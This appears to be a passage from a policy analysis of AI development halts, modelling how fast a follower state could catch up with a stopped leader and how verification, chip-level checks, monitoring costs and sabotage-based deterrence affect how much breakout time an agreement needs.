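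Gan has worked out this effect in the most detail, in a model of two powers, a leader and a follower. The model calculates catch-up time rather than breakout time, but both shrink for the same reason.

### How a follower gains on a stopped leader

The follower in Gan's model advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means picking up what the leader already knows. G is the gap in capability when the leader stops, a is the speed of the follower's own research in units of capability per month, and δ (delta) is the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month.

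In the simplest version of the model, a stays constant. The gap then shrinks by a + δG in the first month. Own research removes the same amount every month, but diffusion removes a fixed share of what is left, so its contribution fades. After t months the gap is:

Gap = (G + a/δ) e^(−δt) − a/δ

The follower catches up when this reaches zero, which happens when e^(δt) = 1 + δG/a. Taking logarithms gives the catch-up time, T*:

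T* = (1/δ) ln(1 + u), where u = δG/a

Here u is the ratio of what the follower is learning from the leader to what it is learning from its own research at the moment the leader stops. If u is 4, the follower is learning four times as much from the leader.

Before the halt, a follower that was keeping pace moved at a + δG a month, so its raw lag was G/(a + δG) months. Dividing the catch-up time by this lag leaves only u:

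T* / raw lead = (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u

In Gan's main scenario, the raw lead is six months and the catch-up time is 12, so the ratio is 2 and u is about 3.9. Diffusion therefore supplies u/(1 + u), or 80%, of the follower's progress when the leader stops. At first the follower closes about 17% of the original gap each month, including 13 percentage points through diffusion. It would catch up in six months at that pace, but diffusion fades, so 31% of the gap remains after six months and takes another six to close.

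In the full model, the follower's research also speeds up as its chips and its own AI improve. Fitted to the same six and 12 months, the model gives estimates of 81% for diffusion's share of the follower's initial progress and 10.6% a month for δ, so the simple formula is a fair guide.

The formula also covers a leader that slows down without stopping. In this example, the follower's own research moves at a fifth of the leader's old speed, so the follower can't overtake a leader that keeps at least that pace. Slowing down still leaves the leader less time to respond. At half its old speed, the leader would stay ahead indefinitely, but the catch-up time would gradually fall from 12 months to just under seven.

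### More chips on both sides

If both powers stop capability research and keep their promises, the gap stays the same. But Gan assumes that each side's computing power still doubles every six months and that the research elasticity is one half, so the research speed that computing power would allow doubles every year.

| Months into the halt | Follower's potential research speed | Catch-up time if it cheats then |
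|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 12 months |
| 6 | 1.4 | 10.3 months |
| 12 | 2 | 8.6 months |
| 18 | 2.8 | 7.1 months |
| 24 | 4 | 5.7 months |

The simple formula gives nearly the same path. Doubling a halves u to just under 2, which shortens the catch-up time to 8.2 months. Doubling a again shortens it to 5.1 months.

The catch-up time only halves as the potential research speed quadruples, because in the model extra chips speed up the follower's own research but not its diffusion. The follower's own research becomes a larger part of the total as the halt goes on. Gan proves that the catch-up time keeps falling towards zero for any follower that does some of its own research and keeps gaining computing power.

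A comparable nuclear deal would freeze Iran's stock of enriched uranium but let it keep installing centrifuges. Inspectors who only weighed the uranium would report no change, even as the breakout time fell every month. A government that compares only the two sides' best models would make the same mistake with AI.

### Rivals closer in strength

Without the leader's help, the follower in the main scenario does research at only 13% of the leader's speed at the same level of capability, which is the speed that 1.7% of the leader's computing power would give. Gan also tries stronger followers that start with the same six-month lag.

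| Follower's own research speed, relative to the leader's | Diffusion's share of its progress | Catch-up time at the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13% (main scenario) | 81% | 12.0 months | 8.6 | 5.7 |
| 27% | 61% | 9.1 | 5.9 | 3.6 |
| 42% | 41% | 7.6 | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| 71% | none | 6.0 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 100% (same compute) | none | 4.4 | 2.4 | 1.2 |

A follower with the leader's compute needs 4.4 months to make the progress that took the leader six, because the leader had fewer chips then.

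China is probably not in the top row. In the earlier comparison of four actors, it had 4 million H100-equivalents, one-eighth of America's 32 million. With a research elasticity of one half, China could do research at 35% of the American speed. Gan's equations give a catch-up time of about eight months at the start of a halt, falling to three months after two years. The top row would fit China only if its developers got much less research out of each chip than American developers did.

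If the two powers start with equally capable models, catch-up time is zero, since whoever cheats is ahead at once. Gan asks instead how long the cheat would need to build a lead large enough to be decisive:

Time = (1/γ) ln[1 + (e^(γΔ) − 1) e^(−γd)]

The halt has lasted d months. Potential research speed grows at a monthly rate of γ (gamma), which is ln 2/12, or about 0.058, if the speed doubles every year. The decisive lead is the progress a full-speed developer would make in Δ months from the start of the halt.

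If a decisive lead is 12 months and a halt has lasted a year, e^(γΔ) is 2 and e^(−γd) is one half. The square bracket is then 1.5, so building the lead would take ln 1.5 divided by 0.058, or 7.0 months. It would have taken 12 months on the first day of the halt, and would take 3.9 months after two years.

### Which inputs matter most

Gan tests three ways to slow the follower in the main scenario, all from the first day.

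| Change | Catch-up time |
|---|---|
| None | 12.0 months |
| Halve the growth of the follower's research capacity | 13.3 months |
| Cut the follower's own research speed by a quarter | 13.5 months |
| Halve diffusion | 14.9 months |

The cuts compared here differ in size, which makes diffusion seem to matter most. Small cuts of equal size have equal effects in the formula, where reducing either diffusion or the follower's own research by 10% adds about 0.6 months. In the full equations, halving the follower's own research speed raises the catch-up time to nearly 16 months, slightly longer than halving diffusion does.

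At an elasticity of one half, though, a rival would have to deprive the follower of three-quarters of its chips to halve its research speed. Taking half of them would add a little under two months. At the start of a halt, then, better security and stricter limits on distillation look like a better option than export controls, if they can halve diffusion. Gan doesn't estimate the cost or effectiveness of any of these measures.

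The order changes as the halt goes on. The next table applies each change from the first day of a two-year halt. It uses the simple formula, which gives slightly shorter times than the full model.

| Change | Catch-up time after two years |
|---|---|
| None | 5.1 months |
| Halve diffusion | 6.0 months |
| Cut the follower's own research speed by a quarter | 6.3 months |
| Halve the growth of its research capacity | 8.2 months |

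Slower growth makes the least difference on the first day and by far the most after two years, because its effect accumulates. A government should worry most about leaks if it expects a short halt, and about how many chips its rival is adding if it expects a long one.

There is therefore some reason to doubt the assumed growth rate. Emberson estimates that the world's AI computing power doubles every seven months, close to Gan's six. You's slower estimate of nine months, based on chip sales, would leave a catch-up time of 7.1 months after two years, by the simple formula, instead of 5.1. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that growth will slow because larger projects take longer to complete and investors will want to see returns before they pay for the next one.

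A halt could further slow the growth of computing power, since nobody would need new chips for large training runs. But companies would still want chips to serve customers with existing models, and a cheat could use those chips for research. Gan's model leaves out any effect of the agreement on this growth.

### How far to trust the numbers

Gan describes the figures as a scenario, not as estimates of any country's capabilities. The 12-month catch-up time is an input to Gan's model, taken from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026. That paper puts the American raw lead at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms. Both figures are judgements, and the paper shows no calculation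 for them.

The 80% share for diffusion is inferred from the same two numbers. If the raw lead is four months, the formula gives diffusion 94% of the follower's progress, and the catch-up time after two years of halt would be 6.8 months. If the raw lead is eight months, those figures are 58% and 4.1 months. The conclusion that catch-up time shrinks during a halt is therefore much more reliable than any estimate of when it would reach a given length.

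Diffusion also probably doesn't follow such a smooth law. Epoch AI suggests a "four minute mile" effect, in which one developer's breakthrough persuades others that it can be done, and they put a lot of effort into copying it. A leader that has stopped makes no new breakthroughs, so this part of diffusion might decline faster than Gan assumes.

A larger problem is that Gan holds the gap fixed for as long as both sides comply, which assumes that the follower's researchers learn nothing from the leader during the halt. In practice, they could spend two years reading, hiring and talking to people without training a forbidden model. They would then begin a breakout already knowing much of what the leader knew, so the catch-up time would fall faster than in Gan's path, even if nobody bought another chip.

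A power that catches up with a stopped leader may also still be short of a dangerous capability. Suppose the leader stops at the Automated Coder and the danger begins with an AI that surpasses all scientists. The table below extends Gan's equations to that end point. In each case, one power cheats, the other stays stopped, and computing power keeps doubling every six months.

| When the cheating starts | Follower reaches the leader's level | Follower reaches the dangerous level | Leader reaches the dangerous level |
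|---|---|---|---|
| First day | 12 months | 48 months | 18 months |
| After one year | 8.6 months | 37 months | 11 months |
| After two years | 5.7 months | 27 months | 6.5 months |

Once the follower has caught up, it has nobody to learn from, so it covers the rest of the path slowly. This is also why the leader still finishes first in the baseline run, even after pausing for 36 months. By the end of the pause, the leader's computing power has doubled six times and its research can go eight times as fast. It covers the 18-month path in 3.6 months and finishes in month 39.6, while the follower would finish in month 48.

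The leader's victory in the baseline depends on how weak the follower is. With one-eighth of the leader's computing power and the same six-month lag, a follower that cheated from the first day would finish in about month 33, before the leader had restarted. It would have to use all its research chips without alerting the inspectors. That is hardly realistic under a strict treaty but might be possible under a loose one, so the baseline result offers little reassurance.

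The table also suggests that the follower has more to fear from a long halt than the leader does. Two years into a halt, the leader could reach the dangerous level in 6.5 months, about a quarter of the time the follower would need. A Chinese government in the follower's position could reasonably object to an agreement that let American companies keep adding chips, even if China could add them at the same rate.

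### Other estimates of the same effect

People argued about this effect, under the name "compute overhang", long before Gan's model. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, an account of the 2023 debate over a proposed six-month pause, lists it as one of two reasons the world might be worse off after the pause. Chips would have improved during the pause, so developers could then take a larger step at once.

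*Cruxes for overhang* describes two simple possibilities for what happens when a developer resumes work after a pause. In one, progress follows an underlying curve, and the developer jumps to where it would have been without the pause. In the other, the developer continues at its old speed, so the whole pause counts as delay. The essay places the truth somewhere between the two.

In Gan's equations, too, a halt delays AI by only part of its length, because progress is faster afterwards. If research resumes at full speed after the halt, a 12-month halt postpones the AI that surpasses all scientists by about five months, and a 36-month halt postpones it by about 22.

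*Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* finds that technologies rarely make up lost ground so quickly after stopping. It happened partly with land speed records, though it didn't last, and something similar may have happened with the US navy between the world wars. But the paper looks at what happens after a period in which people put very little effort into a technology. AI chips have other uses, so their makers could keep improving and selling them throughout a halt. The historical cases are therefore a better guide to a halt that stops chip production as well.

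The strongest version of the worry concerns the AI Futures Project's Plan A, which would restrain software from about 2030 while letting computing power grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, by Tom Davidson, compares the extra chips to dry wood piled up in a city while a fire burns outside the gates. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing power would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. On that estimate, the explosion would be 25 times as fast as without the plan if the deal collapsed in 2033, and about 600 times as fast if it collapsed in 2040.

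A fivefold speed-up from tenfold compute implies a research elasticity of about 0.7, higher than Gan's 0.5. With so many chips, the difference between the speed-ups these two values imply grows quickly.

| If the deal collapses in | Growth in compute | One year of progress, elasticity 0.7 | One year of progress, elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100-fold | 15 days | 37 days |
| 2040 | 10,000-fold | 14 hours | 4 days |

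Readers in the LessWrong discussion of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objected that AI progress depends on more than computing power. One commenter wrote that if an experiment takes a week to run, more chips won't produce the result any sooner. Another thought that AI models acquire new skills too slowly for a fast breakout, because developers have to retrain them each time.

The objection is strong against the most extreme figures. If a tenth of a year's research were waiting that nobody could shorten, the year's progress would take at least five weeks, however many chips a state had. The same limit applies to Gan's proof that catch-up time falls towards zero, because the equations include no minimum waiting time. The objection has little force against the earlier part of Gan's path, because a fall from 12 months to six requires a much smaller speed-up.

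Algorithms build up during a halt, as chips do. Under Plan A, companies may research new algorithms if they publish them, and an international body then decides which are too dangerous to use. Forethought notes that anyone who cheated could adopt all the banned methods almost at once. The number of states and companies with enough chips to do so would also rise through the 2030s.

Plan A would also narrow the United States' lead over China in computing power. Before the deal, the United States has about ten times as much as China. By 2040 it has less than twice as much, with 35% of the world's total to China's 20%. In Gan's comparison of followers, that moves China from near the top of the table to near the bottom, where the time to respond is shortest.

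The AI Futures Project accepts that unused chips could cause a very fast takeoff if an international agreement dissolved. It proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each power puts its data centres where the other can destroy them in response to cheating. Davidson doubts that a government would carry out the threat. To stop the cheating power from rebuilding, the other side would also have to destroy its chip factories and AI-run industry, which by then would make up most of the physical economy, and would lose its own in return.

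### Freezing chips and research

Davidson would rather begin by banning new chips and chip factories, and let capabilities grow slowly through better software. In Gan's equations, if both sides completely freeze their computing power from the first day, the follower needs about 15 months to catch up. This is longer than 12 months because the follower gains no chips while catching up. The time stays at about 15 months as long as the freeze lasts and nobody's methods improve.

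*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) supports the idea that chips determine how fast AI advances. It combines a model of AI progress with OpenAI's forecasts of its own computing budget up to 2030, and finds that slower growth in computing power substantially delays AI's ability to do longer tasks. This finding concerns developers who are still working, so it helps show how much a freeze would slow a breakout, but not how long a halt would hold.

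A freeze on chip production does much less if research into methods continues. Suppose methods become three times as efficient each year, the historical rate that Scher and colleagues use, and that this helps a state's research as much as tripling its chips would. Potential research speed then rises as fast as if the number of chips doubled every seven and a half months, and the catch-up time would fall almost as quickly as in Gan's main scenario.

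MIRI's draft treaty would cap chip production and ban some research. It needs these limits because Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades, long enough for even slow growth to add up. If cheating, exemptions and better methods together doubled a state's effective computing power every five years, it would double four times during a 20-year halt. Gan's follower gets the same four doublings in two years, which cuts its catch-up time by about half. Lifland also thinks that making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown, so a two-year path leaves out most of the period that matters.

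Better software methods may leak to secret programmes, and they may also produce models that are harder to oversee. With plenty of chips, developers can run large models that reason in readable text, while the most efficient designs may reason in a form that people can't read. The Forethought essay leaves open which approach is safer overall.

Davidson argues for starting with a freeze because it is easier to undo. If software progress proved too dangerous, governments could allow more chips later, although building them would take time. If they let the chips accumulate first and then found they couldn't verify the agreement, they would have to destroy enormously valuable data centres and factories.

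## How much breakout time is enough?

Breakout time is long enough if other states can discover that a state is racing, agree on what they have found and respond effectively before it has a dangerous capability. Barnett and Scher listed how long this needs to be as an open question in May 2025. Proposed answers range from a few hours to three years, mainly because they assume different responses.

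The condition is a sum:

Detection + agreement + response < breakout time

Gan cites a 1989 US government assessment of how to verify the START nuclear treaty. It split the problem in the same way, into collecting information, judging whether any cheating mattered strategically, and having countermeasures ready in time.

Detection time starts when the racing state decides to race, so it includes preparations that outsiders can't see. How long other states have to act depends on how they intend to respond. States that intend to stop the racing state have until it reaches the dangerous level. A leading state that intends to restart its own research and stay ahead has only until the racing state catches up, which can be much sooner.

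### How long each part takes

The IAEA sets its detection goals by how much work a state would still have to do to build a weapon. It aims to detect the diversion of fresh highly enriched uranium within a month, but allows a year for low-enriched uranium, which the state would still have to enrich. An AI halt could apply the same principle, with more frequent checks the closer its permitted models are to dangerous capability.

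Agreeing that a violation happened can take much longer than detecting it. The 2015 Iran deal allowed up to 24 days to settle a dispute over access to a suspicious site. But after American satellites spotted a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in 1983, Moscow did not admit until 1989 that the radar violated the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences.

Governments can also be slow to respond. The Iran deal let a member bring back UN sanctions 30 days after a formal complaint. Britain, France and Germany filed one in August 2025, six years after inspectors first found that Iran had exceeded the deal's limits. The United States had restored its own sanctions long before, but Iran's breakout time had still fallen to about a week.

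For AI, Koopmanschap and Barten describe two last resorts. If all the chips are in monitored facilities, each facility's operator can cut its power from a single point. Governments could also stop chip production, because only a handful of factories make the essential parts. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only whether these steps are technically feasible and leave out sovereignty, which matters here because a government that had decided to race would order its operators to keep the power on. Stopping production would also do little against a state that already had enough chips.

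The table gives rough totals for four cases, combining the Iran deal's 24 days with figures from earlier sections: one to six months to mobilise a national project, the year that Wolfsthal said governments would need to organise a response to Iran, and an 8% yearly chance of finding a hidden site.

| Case | Detection | Agreement | Response | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State seizes monitored chips, whose licences then run out | 1 day | 24 days | up to 1 month | under 2 months |
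| State seizes monitored chips, and its rival restarts research | 1 day | 24 days | 1–6 months | 2–7 months |
| State seizes monitored chips, and governments organise as slowly as for Iran | 1 month | included in the response | 12 months | 13 months |
| State uses a hidden site, and its rival restarts research | about 8 years | 24 days | 1–6 months | over 8 years |

In the earlier comparison, China would need 11 to 32 months to build the dangerous model under a strict halt, and the United States would need 5 to 19 months. The first total is short enough for both countries. The 13-month total is too long for much of the American range and for the fastest Chinese case. The total in the last row would be short enough only against a secret programme with few chips and little outside help.

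Restarting is also a poor response for the weaker power. If the United States broke out, China would probably lose the race even if it resumed research the same day. It would need some way to stop the American project, such as chip licences or sabotage.

### Checks built into the chips

The shortest published figure comes from *Part III* of a study of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (Aarne and Petrie, 2025). This proposed technology would place a tamper-resistant processor beside each AI chip to prove to outsiders what the chip is doing. The processor could also block forbidden work.

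In the version that only provides proof, every member keeps chips it could use freely. If one member broke the rules, the others would know almost immediately and could abandon the limits too. To gain from cheating, a state would have to do something decisive extremely quickly, perhaps within hours, and Aarne and Petrie do not think this is currently plausible. If they are right, a few hours of warning could be enough.

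They support it with a simple model of two equal powers. An agreement is stable if:

V × (1 − d) × p < 1

V is the value of winning the race, where keeping the agreement has a value of 1. The chance that a race ends in catastrophe is d, and p is the chance that the first to cheat goes on to win. If V is 1.5 and d is 10%, cheating is worse than keeping the agreement as long as p is below 74%. Fast detection keeps p close to 50%, because the other side starts racing almost as soon as the cheat does. But the limit on p is sensitive to how much a state values winning, and drops to 56% if V is 2.

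The argument works much better for equally matched states than for the United States and China. Leaving an agreement may take hours, but mobilising a project takes months, and the American project would then finish in about half the time China's would need. An American government could estimate p at well above 74% even if China responded at once.

The checks also miss chips that lack the hardware and chips that a government says it lost in transit. Abandoning the limits in response would start the race that the agreement was meant to prevent. Aarne and Petrie warn that this race could be extremely fast, because many unrestricted chips would be ready for use.

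Chips that enforce the rules themselves would allow a less dangerous response. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each version of the rules might last one to three months, after which a chip locks unless enough governments have approved an update or extension. If operating licences lasted as long, refusing to renew them would stop a racing state's chips within three months. But a state that secretly found a way around the locks could break the rules while its rivals' chips still enforced them. Partly for this reason, Aarne and Petrie expect agreements based on proof of compliance alone to be more stable.

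### A limit set by the time to danger

The September 2026 LessWrong essay that took the Iran deal as its model proposes choosing limits that leave plenty of time for a slow response, rather than trying to speed it up.

A harmless model can be quick to develop into a dangerous one. The essay therefore proposes basing the limit on how long a skilled, well-funded team would need to get from the permitted models to dangerous ones. It counts AI as dangerous if it can do AI research fully by itself or help people attack others with biological weapons.

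The essay recommends an estimated breakout time of at least two to three years, so that the true figure is very likely to be at least one. A year would give slow institutions time to react, though the essay describes this threshold as somewhat arbitrary. The margin allows for overestimates. If the true figure is a third of the estimate, aiming for three years still leaves one year, while aiming for one leaves only four months.

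That allows for an estimate three times too long. The earlier calculation for a state with 500,000 chips had a median of 30 months and an 80% range of 20 to 47 months. A threefold margin is therefore generous if the uncertainty is only about building and training, but less so if experts also disagree about where the danger begins, which can change the estimate by more than a year.

A pause can permit stronger models without shortening breakout time if it permits fewer chips. In the essay's example, a pause that allows GPT-6 and a certain number of chips has about the same breakout time as one that allows only the weaker Claude Fable 5.0 but twice as many chips. The essay doesn't use Gan's equations, but they show how such a trade might work. The table gives the highest permitted level on Gan's scale, where 0 is the Automated Coder and 1 is an AI that surpasses all scientists. It assumes a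 research elasticity of one half, a fixed stock of chips and no better methods.

| Chips a racing project could use | One-year target | Two-year target | Three-year target |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of the leader's research chips | 0.36 | 0.11 | below 0 |
| A quarter | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| A tenth | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| A hundredth | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.69 |

If projects could use all the leader's chips, governments aiming for a three-year breakout time would have to stop before the Automated Coder. If projects could use only a tenth of the chips, governments could allow models more than a third of the way along the scale.

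The essay also proposes that regulators lower the limit when methods leak. If a leaked method made AI 20% more efficient, they might order the deletion of a model 20% more powerful than its predecessor. Under a two-year target, a leak that tripled efficiency would cut the permitted level in the table from 0.50 to 0.32 for a project with a tenth of the chips. Regulators could keep the level at 0.50 by cutting that tenth to a thirtieth.

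The better reason for giving AI a bigger margin than uranium is that its final stage is harder to predict. Engineers can calculate how much enrichment work remains, but they can only guess how much AI will speed up its own development, which largely decides how long the final stage takes. The essay instead argues that AI needs a bigger margin because it speeds up its own development, while enriched uranium doesn't help to enrich more. That difference is real, but uranium's final stage is also short because most of the enrichment work comes early, which is why the Iran deal capped enrichment far below weapons grade.

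The essay's most drastic proposal is to destroy the weights of at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. The pause is supposed to guarantee two to three years of breakout time, but the author thinks that AI is only one or two years from fully automating its own research. To meet the target, governments would have to move the starting point back by deleting models, or restrict chips severely. Deleting the strongest models would also deprive followers of the best source for distillation.

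Deleting models would add little breakout time on its own, because developers that kept their data, code and chips could repeat the main training run within weeks, and everyone else could use open-weight models instead. The companies have also built stronger models since September, and by the same reasoning those should now be deleted too. The proposal makes sense only if combined with strict limits on chips, and even then nobody could confirm that every copy was gone.

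### When cheating stops paying

Gan asks how much time would make governments prefer to keep their word. In this game, two countries decide whether to pause, how much to spend on monitoring each other, and whether to cheat. Each outcome has a value for a country:

| Outcome | Value |
|---|---|
| It cheats and the rival doesn't respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both countries stay halted | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
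| It stays halted while the rival breaks out | 0.6 |

Gan chose these numbers for illustration, assuming a 10% chance of catastrophe if both countries stay halted, 20% if one races and 40% if both do.

If the rival discovers the cheating in time, it restarts its own research and both countries race, so cheating is worth 1.0 instead of 3.2. Keeping the agreement is worth 2.5. The two choices are worth the same on average when the chance of timely detection is (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or about 32%.

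If monitoring finds cheating an average of m times a month, it has a 1 − e^(−mw) chance of finding it within w months. For that chance to be at least 32%, m has to be at least 0.383/w. With a response window of 12 months, m has to be at least 0.032, or one finding every 31 months on average.

Monitoring at rate m costs each country 27m in the same units. Since a halt is worth 1.5 more than a race, neither country will accept more than 1.5/27, or 0.056 findings a month. The agreement can work only if monitoring is strong enough to deter cheating and cheap enough for both countries to accept:

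0.383/w ≤ m ≤ 0.056

An agreement to halt is worth the cost of enough monitoring only if the response window is at least 6.9 months. In Gan's main scenario, the follower's catch-up time, which sets the window, starts at 12 months and shrinks as both sides add chips. It falls below 6.9 months in month 18.9 of the halt, after which the countries would prefer to race.

Cheaper monitoring postpones that date, and a slower restart brings it forward.

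| Cost of monitoring | No delay before restarting | One month's delay | Two months' delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | month 31.8 | month 30.6 | month 25.4 |
| As assumed | month 18.9 | month 14.8 | month 10.9 |
| Double | never workable | never workable | never workable |

Gan's pause lasts 36 months. After month 31.8, it would end on schedule before a cheat could catch up, so the top-left figure is not really a breakdown.

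A restart within two months is optimistic for a government that has stood down its researchers. On the middle row's assumptions, a four-month delay would end support around month 4, and a delay of more than about five months would rule out the agreement from the start. Support would also end sooner if the follower were stronger. The earlier estimate puts China's research speed at about 35% of America's, which would end support between month 2.5 and month 8.

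If the agreement also commits the follower to match the leader's safety research, and inspectors can verify this, cooperation becomes less risky and therefore more valuable. Gan estimates that support would then last until month 25.5.

Gan's 32% chance of catching a breakout is enough to deter a government that weighs costs and benefits the way the players in the game do, but 68% of actual breakouts would still succeed. Monitoring would have to be six times as intensive to catch 90% of them within the first 12-month window. Both countries would pay for that only if each unit of monitoring cost less than about 30% of the unit cost Gan uses.

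The threat to restart also has to be believable. In the game, racing is worth 1.0 to a country whose rival has broken out, and waiting is worth 0.6. But the development model behind Gan's scenario gives a race an 80% chance of catastrophe, twice the game's figure. At that risk the leader would rather keep waiting, and the follower would know it. Racing would become safe enough for the threat to work only after about six months of safety research, and support would end in month 10.4. If the estimated danger is much lower, the countries gain so little from a halt that support ends almost immediately.

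### Why the targets differ

| Source | Time needed | What the clock measures |
|---|---|---|
| Iran deal | 1 year | Decision to enough uranium for one bomb |
| LessWrong essay | 2–3 years estimated, at least 1 in fact | Permitted model to dangerous model |
| Gan | 6.9 months | Start of cheating to catching up with a stopped leader |
| Aarne and Petrie | Hours | Start of cheating to a decisive act |

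Aarne and Petrie can accept the shortest time because automatic checks replace inspectors and the response is simply to leave the agreement. The essay proposes the longest because it assumes governments will react slowly and allows a margin for bad estimates. Gan's figure is lower mainly because it is meant to make cheating a bad bet, while the essay's is meant to let other states stop a cheat who tries anyway.

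A halt can pass Gan's test but fail the essay's. When Gan's halt begins, the leader is 18 months from an AI that surpasses all scientists, so the halt misses a two-year target. A target has to hold for the fastest member, and the follower's catch-up time doesn't show whether it does.

A response window long enough for governments to act may still be too short for researchers to make AI safe. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a country that pauses for safety research while a rival threatens to catch up. The pause must last until researchers have learned enough to bring the risk of resuming below a chosen ceiling. In the paper's example, that takes 35.5 months, but the country's lead allows only 12. A mutual halt removes the 12-month deadline, but Gan's agreement would lose support after 18.9 months, or 31.8 if monitoring cost half as much. All these inputs are illustrative.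 If the real gap is anything like this large, governments would have to extend the response window repeatedly while the research continued.

### The price of a long target

If research elasticity is one half, doubling the breakout time without lowering the permitted level of AI requires cutting the chips available to a racing project by three-quarters. The United States has about 32 million H100-equivalents, so a cut of that size to the whole stock would leave 8 million. Governments could instead keep the chips and permit only weaker models, but people would then lose any benefits that stronger models might have brought to medicine, science and the economy. Barnett and Scher would reduce this loss by allowing narrow AI for biology and medicine during a moratorium, and by permitting more as researchers learn what is safe.

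Stricter limits are also harder to negotiate. Aarne and Petrie point out that most ways of preserving the balance of power require a leading state to share or give up a very significant technological advantage. Barnett and Scher add that central control over computing creates a major risk of authoritarian rule. They also want a halt that would survive changes of government better than the Iran deal did.

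A longer breakout-time target reduces the need for inspections. In Gan's game, the monitoring needed for deterrence is inversely proportional to the response window, so doubling the window halves the monitoring required. States that distrust inspectors might prefer to give up more chips and admit fewer inspectors.

A long halt might also slow the safety research it is meant to allow. *AI pause will likely backfire*, a 2023 essay, argues that research on aligning AI with human intentions may be unable to flourish while capabilities work is stopped. It cites the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when researchers had no general AI system to study and relied on theory and small experiments. This objection is weaker now, because a halt today would leave researchers with far more capable models. It is stronger against the LessWrong essay's target, which could require deleting the models most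 like the dangerous ones.

### The danger of a short one

A government with little time to respond may attack before it is sure it needs to. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think this pressure to attack early will exist with or without a treaty. They propose turning it into a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole control of advanced AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The responses escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centres and, eventually, attacks on targets unrelated to AI.

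One line that Hendrycks has suggested should trigger sabotage is the use of thousands of AIs for fully automated AI research. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis objects that this leaves an extremely short breakout distance. A state could go from ordinary automated programming to a decisive weapon before rivals noticed, and they would need to monitor and react at a speed that seems practically unattainable. Abecassis would put the line much earlier, at advanced chip-making or the concentration of chips in data centres. Rivals could monitor these more easily, but the earlier line would delay some of AI's benefits.

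Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that most projections put months to years between the start of automated research and superintelligence, which they consider plenty of time to disrupt the work. They add that the inspections MAIM encourages could support earlier red lines if the start of automated research proved too late.

A breakout time of "months to years" could be long enough to stop a project or too short. In Gan's full-speed scenario, the second half of the path takes three months. If the project were detected within a month and the dispute lasted 24 days, about five weeks would remain to plan and carry out the sabotage. With a 30-fold speed-up from AI, the second half would take about seven weeks, and the project could finish before the dispute was settled. Abecassis's earlier line is safer unless the slow projections are right.

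Sabotage might also fail to stop a project. Abecassis notes that developers can return to a saved copy of a model, and that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games Abecassis has seen, the United States and China sabotaged each other constantly and both kept advancing. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage is useful even if it only slows a determined rival and forces it to spend money on defences. Delay does help meet the basic condition, because each month added to the breakout is another month to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja also think powerful states could block supplies of the best AI hardware for months or years. But this would do little to slow a state that already had the chips it needed.

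Other critics doubt that governments would know when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find it harder to observe each other's progress than MAIM's proponents acknowledge. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, rejects the comparison with nuclear deterrence, partly because sabotage is less reliable than nuclear retaliation and harder to trace. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM depends on disrupting a project in advance, so it needs neither retaliation nor proof of who carried out the sabotage. They say that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence, and that threats give states leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threats.

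*Against racing to AGI* (2025) predicts that deterrence will be temporary, because better chips and algorithms will keep making dangerous AI easier to build. It describes escalation as a real drawback of deterrence, but notes that an open race also raises that risk, while deterrence might at least gain time for safety research.

Short breakout times could also cause a restart that nobody wants. Two years into Gan's halt, the follower needs 5.7 months to catch up. If the leader takes four months to restart, it has about seven weeks for everything else, and a dispute over access to one suspicious building could use up nearly half of that time. The leader's government would be tempted to resume research as soon as it received an ambiguous report, and its rival, seeing this, would have good reason to do the same.
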